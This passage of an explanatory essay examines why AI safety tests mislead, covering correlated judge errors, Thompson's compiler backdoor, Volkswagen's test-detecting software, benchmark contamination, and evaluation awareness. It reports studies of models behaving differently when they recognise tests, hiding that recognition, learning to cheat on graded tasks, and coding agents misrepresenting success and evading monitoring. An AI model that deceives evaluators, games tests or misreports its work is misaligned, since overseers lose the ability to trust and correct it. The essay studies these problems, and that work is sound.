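In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and by the same calculation the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between three models from Google.

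Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong about a question, every good judge will disagree with it, and the researchers will record a shared error. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key made little difference for ten weaker judges, but those judges were right only 63 per cent of the time, so most of their recorded errors were real. For judges that are right 92 per cent of the time, a few mistakes in the key could account for a large share of the recorded errors.

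They also tried adding five weaker models to six of the strongest. The two groups made quite different mistakes, so the larger panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for the six strong models alone. But the three strongest judges did better still, at 93.3 per cent. A developer adding a checker therefore has to consider its error rate as well as whether its mistakes differ from those of the existing checkers.

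### Two compilers that nobody trusts

People can sometimes gain a lot of confidence from two tools even if they trust neither. The best example is compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into the machine code a computer runs. Developers usually compile each new version of a compiler with an older one.

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how someone could exploit this. An attacker alters a compiler in two ways. It now adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, and it adds both alterations to any compiler it compiles. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the compiler's readable code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler.

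David A. Wheeler published a defence in 2005 that uses a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one B.

1. Compile A's readable code with B. The result, A1, should behave like A, although its machine code is different because B translates differently.
2. Compile A's readable code again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. Compile the same readable code with A itself, and compare the result with A2 bit by bit.

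If A and A1 both do what the readable code says, they must translate any program in the same way, so the two files in the last step will be identical. If A contains Thompson's alteration, it will add the alteration to its own output, and the files will differ unless B has led A1 to add exactly the same thing. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and it exposed the corruption.

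B can be slow and even contain some unrelated attack, as long as it translates A's code correctly. The tester can choose a compiler from an unconnected maker, or one written long before A, so that an attacker would have had to corrupt many compilers in advance. A match shows only that A's machine code corresponds to its readable code, so somebody still has to read that code to make sure it is harmless. The method also requires A to produce exactly the same output every time it compiles the same program.

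Agreement is much stronger evidence here than between two judges. Judges who answer yes or no will often agree by chance or because they share a bias. Two files hundreds of thousands of bytes long don't match by chance. An innocent mistake in B would also be far more likely to make them differ than to make them match.

Reviews of the same system by two language models can't be matched this way, because two correct reviews may use different words and mention different things. An unconnected second model is also harder to find, since Hossain and colleagues found as much overlap between models from different companies as between models from the same company. A developer who wants to count two such reviews as separate evidence has to give both reviewers the same planted flaws and see how many both miss.

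## Systems that respond to being tested

Thompson's altered compiler translated every program correctly except the few that mattered to the attacker, so years of ordinary testing could have failed to expose it. A manufacturer can do something similar with a product that needs regulatory approval, by making it behave well whenever it detects the approval test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

New cars in the United States have to pass an emissions test that follows a fixed procedure. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the test. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together matched the test conditions.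 In a laboratory, for instance, a car's wheels turn on rollers, so nobody has to steer.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in Volkswagen's cars turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and puts the number of cars at nearly half a million.

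More laboratory tests would not have helped, because a car with this software was as likely to pass each one as a car that was clean both in the laboratory and on the road.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured what the cars emitted in normal use. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they found raised levels of nitrogen oxides both in older models and in newer ones that cleaned their exhaust differently. These results led regulators to the software. The researchers got them without reading any code, by measuring the cars under the conditions the regulators cared about, much as the hospital does when it draws X-rays at random from its own patients.

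Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code and knew what it did, and the case involved no deep learning. Regulators might have caught them sooner by reading the code, so secrecy helped the scheme last, but the certificates were worthless because the software could detect the test. Training can also produce a language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody wrote an instruction for this.

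### Leaked questions and chased scores

A language model's test results can also mislead if the test questions got into its training data, which is called **contamination**. If the tax calculator's programmer obtained the accountant's 1,000 test returns, the programmer could write a program that looks up the right answer to each and returns zero for everything else. That program would pass every test but be useless to almost every customer. Contamination breaks the assumption that the test cases played no part in making the system. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train language models on much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and their answers.

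In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect by writing more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old problems. Many of the best models showed hardly any drop.

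Developers can guard against contamination. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it generates many of its test scenarios from scratch for each run and keeps them out of training. The public test sets it uses contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let a developer find and exclude the files, but these don't help if someone copies the questions without them. Anthropic knew of no case in which it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data from its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

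**Optimisation towards the test** can happen even when no questions have leaked. If a supplier trains 20 X-ray networks that each misread 3 images in 1,000, and tests every one on a fresh set of 1,000 images, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one makes no errors. The supplier can then send the hospital only that one. This breaks the assumption that a high score indicates the quality the test was meant to measure. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

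Training can do this far more thoroughly than picking the best of 20. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the share of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But after training, the models also wrote more explicitly in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

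In March 2026, OpenAI examined an earlier stage of o3's training, which rewarded the model only for solving hard tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training contained no such tests. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify a log, the rate of misbehaviour then fell from 95.2 per cent late in this stage to 0.7 per cent in the released model. The share of runs in which the model reasoned about oversight or grading also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped putting its thoughts about oversight into words.

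Improving a test score can still improve the system. OpenAI built tests from real incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, and found that progress on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. When developers try to raise a score, it seems to remain most reliable if the test closely resembles the work that people will give the system.

### When a model recognises the test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It breaks the assumption that a system treats an input in a test as it would treat the same input in use. Even a random sample of real tasks doesn't restore that assumption if something else about the setting shows the model that it is being tested.

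Models have been good at recognizing tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83. The models also overestimated how many of the transcripts came from tests.

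*WARP* measured the effect of this recognition on six models that operate a web browser. The tests hide an attacker's instructions in a web page and record how often the model follows them. On each of four benchmarks, the models classified more than half the runs as tests. When the researchers added an explicit statement that the run was an evaluation, attacks on one benchmark succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often. An unrelated statement of the same length did not have this effect, so on that benchmark a model that recognises the test looks safer than it otherwise would.

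Researchers can't always rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

### A gap in the unexpected direction

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models behaved worse in a test than in real use. The usual fear is that models will behave better in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. The study covered long tasks in which a model working on its own encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Infobae reports that the researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in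 anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models succeeded less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. What mattered more was what they took the test to be measuring:

| Objective that the model inferred | Success in the test |
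|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3 per cent |
| Resisting malicious planted instructions (incorrect) | 22.8 per cent |
| All attempts | 46.1 per cent |

The low figure makes sense. A model should ignore instructions planted by an attacker, so one that mistook a genuine warning for an attack would presumably ignore the warning and fail. This would be an honest mistake, and the model would make it less often where nothing suggested a test.

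These percentages alone don't prove that the inferred objective caused the difference, because some tasks may make it easier both to guess the objective and to act correctly. Hsu and Arnesen tested this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it substantially. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when, in its reasoning, it took them as a test of ability than when it took them as a test of safety.

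Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test runs with real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Some of the gap may not be due to awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can mistake a test for real work and still behave differently in its actual job, because the test left out something important.

The browser tests, however, erred on the unsafe side, and the gap between test results and real use varied greatly between models. Such variation can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model succeeds in 50 per cent of test runs and 60 per cent of real uses, while another succeeds in 40 per cent of test runs and 77 per cent of real uses. The second model has the lower test score but does much better in use. In practice, rankings seem to have held up better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that models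 with higher test scores still tended to do better in real use. The company concludes that the test remains useful for comparing models, a more modest use than predicting how often they will misbehave.

Anthropic produced a different case of a model behaving worse when tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed graded tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on such tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. Yet Anthropic could get it to comply with harmful requests by presenting them as graded tasks. Testers would have wrongly judged this model dangerous everywhere if they had always used a visible grader, and safe if they had never used one.

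### Why safety is hard to measure

The writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky anticipated much of this in 2022. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, he wishes AI safety research were like car safety research. Carmakers crash test cars and drive new models in quiet places, and the results are a good guide to what will happen on the road. He gives four reasons why good test results may be less informative for AI.

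Karnofsky calls one problem with testing the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career. If researchers change a model's training and then observe less deception, the model may be deceiving less, deceiving more skilfully, or deceiving only when it is unlikely to be caught. Karnofsky notes that the last outcome could still be useful if audits were common enough, since the model would then behave well most of the time.

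Karnofsky worries that an AI system might behave well for as long as people could shut it down, and that no test could show what it would do afterwards. Shakespeare's King Lear has a similar problem with two of his daughters, who flatter him while he holds power and show their contempt once he has given it to them. Karnofsky also compares the problem with the Volkswagen case, where he guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on the road and understand the software. For an AI system, the equivalent of the road test would be a real opportunity to take control from people, which nobody should give it, and the system may be too opaque to inspect.

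His third reason was that the AI systems of the time couldn't deceive their supervisors in the way he feared, so studying them was like studying human medicine in mice. That is much less true now, as the measurements of covert actions in o3 illustrate. His last reason was that people have no experience of anything vastly more capable than themselves, and methods that worked on human-like systems could fail without any sign.

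The King Lear problem is the hardest to answer. A company can make its tests more varied and draw them from real use, but they will all still take place while people are in charge. The problem affects only claims about what a system would do with an opportunity that has never come up. By Karnofsky's argument, tests give people no reason to change what they already believed about this, but that doesn't make the system more likely to be dangerous. The problem gives a hospital no reason to doubt a network's error rate on X-rays, because the hospital can observe the conditions in which it will use the network.

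In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Arithmetic can support this reasoning. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model conceals serious misbehaviour. Suppose also that a concealing model has a 50 per cent chance of a spotless record, while an honest model has only a 5 per cent chance, because well-meaning models usually slip up occasionally. A spotless record then multiplies the odds of concealment by ten and raises its probability to about 9 per cent.

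On the same figures, a record with the usual few slips should be reassuring, since it lowers the probability of concealment to about 0.5%. An evaluator who found every possible result alarming would learn nothing from the tests. The figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often a concealing model would have a spotless record. Better training might also give an honest model an excellent chance of a spotless record, in which case that result would no longer count against it.

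### Questions about behaviour

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do, rather than observing what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticizes tests of this kind, which typically offer a short text and a few fixed answers. One widely cited collection includes a question in which the model is babysitting and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Few models would get that wrong, and it is hard to see what a right answer shows about a model that runs a company's computers.

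Psychologists say a questionnaire has **construct validity** if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, people whose answers suggest they are extraverted should also behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety questionnaires would need to meet two conditions. A model's answers must match what it does when it runs in an agent scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and outside information. Its behaviour must also carry over from one real situation to another.

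They particularly doubt that a model's answers match its actions. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive a long stream of office chat, emails and files, in which colleagues arrange lunch and one of them mentions tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to infer that this message concerned it. It could also choose among a huge number of actions instead of two answers, and each action would change what it saw next.

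They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that it is an open question whether answers predict actions. They also accept questionnaires for other purposes, such as measuring how well a model predicts people's moral judgments. A researcher who wants to defend a safety questionnaire could compare models' answers with their behavior as agents and report the correlation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest how demanding this comparison would be. They had models carry out tasks, which is much closer to real use than answering a question, and still found gaps of up to 37 points.

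### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model and has a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, researchers tried this with four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For one of the models, they fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, when the rate changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests. When the researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised the standard tests at least 98.9 per cent of the time.

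It is easier to get the direction right than the rate, but this is good evidence that realism makes tests more informative. The replay method works best for conversation. If an agent edits files or searches a database, it may act differently from its predecessor, and another model then has to invent the tools' replies. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the test, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying old conversations also misses requests that people only start making once the new model is available.

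Adding convincing detail to a test may not stop a model from recognizing it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. This complicates safety testing, because many of the situations developers most want to test rarely arise in ordinary work.

### Watching real use

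Road measurements exposed Volkswagen, and developers can likewise study what their models do for customers. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same share. Because these sessions were not tests, testing could not have prompted the behaviour.

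Rare events are hard to rule out by observation. Even if the 8,600 sessions had contained no serious cases, the rule of three would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 2,900. OpenAI adds that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and that its researchers' work is not typical of other people's. As with driverless taxis, people also learn of a failure only after it has happened.

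In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models also sometimes mistook real work for a test, and one did so in nearly a quarter of cases. A model that makes this mistake might treat a real person's files as part of the test.

### Measuring awareness from the inside

Models often don't mention that they have recognised a test, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in the models' internal activity. Anthropic applies interpretability tools to transcripts of its automated audits and has a judge score the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. Readers can't correct the audit's findings without knowing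 whether awareness made the model look better or worse.

These detectors also need testing, to find out how often they miss awareness. OpenAI validates its detection methods on remarks that models openly make about being tested, and wants to do so while models still make them. This gives a detection rate for awareness that a model puts into words. The rate for silent awareness could be lower, for the same reason that audits may catch planted flaws more often than natural ones. Training models not to show signs of awareness would make awareness harder to detect if it taught them only to hide it.

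Anthropic's published view has become more cautious over the year. In February it wrote that awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on whether the model went along with harmful requests, and had not prevented the company from learning about important problems. A later risk report, described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand more about how people monitor them. Anthropic plans to base more test scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep separate arguments for safety, such as those based on monitoring models in use, that would hold even if the tests were unrealistic. OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests with observation and with auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. It warns that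 evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests an easier measurement that developers could report with every safety test. They can run the test several times, describing its purpose to the model differently each time, and measure how much the score changes. If it hardly changes, they have some reason to expect the same behaviour when there is no test. A change of 30 points would show that the score depends heavily on what the model infers they want. The method needs no access to the model's internal activity, but it covers only the descriptions developers think to try, and a model may not treat those descriptions as true.
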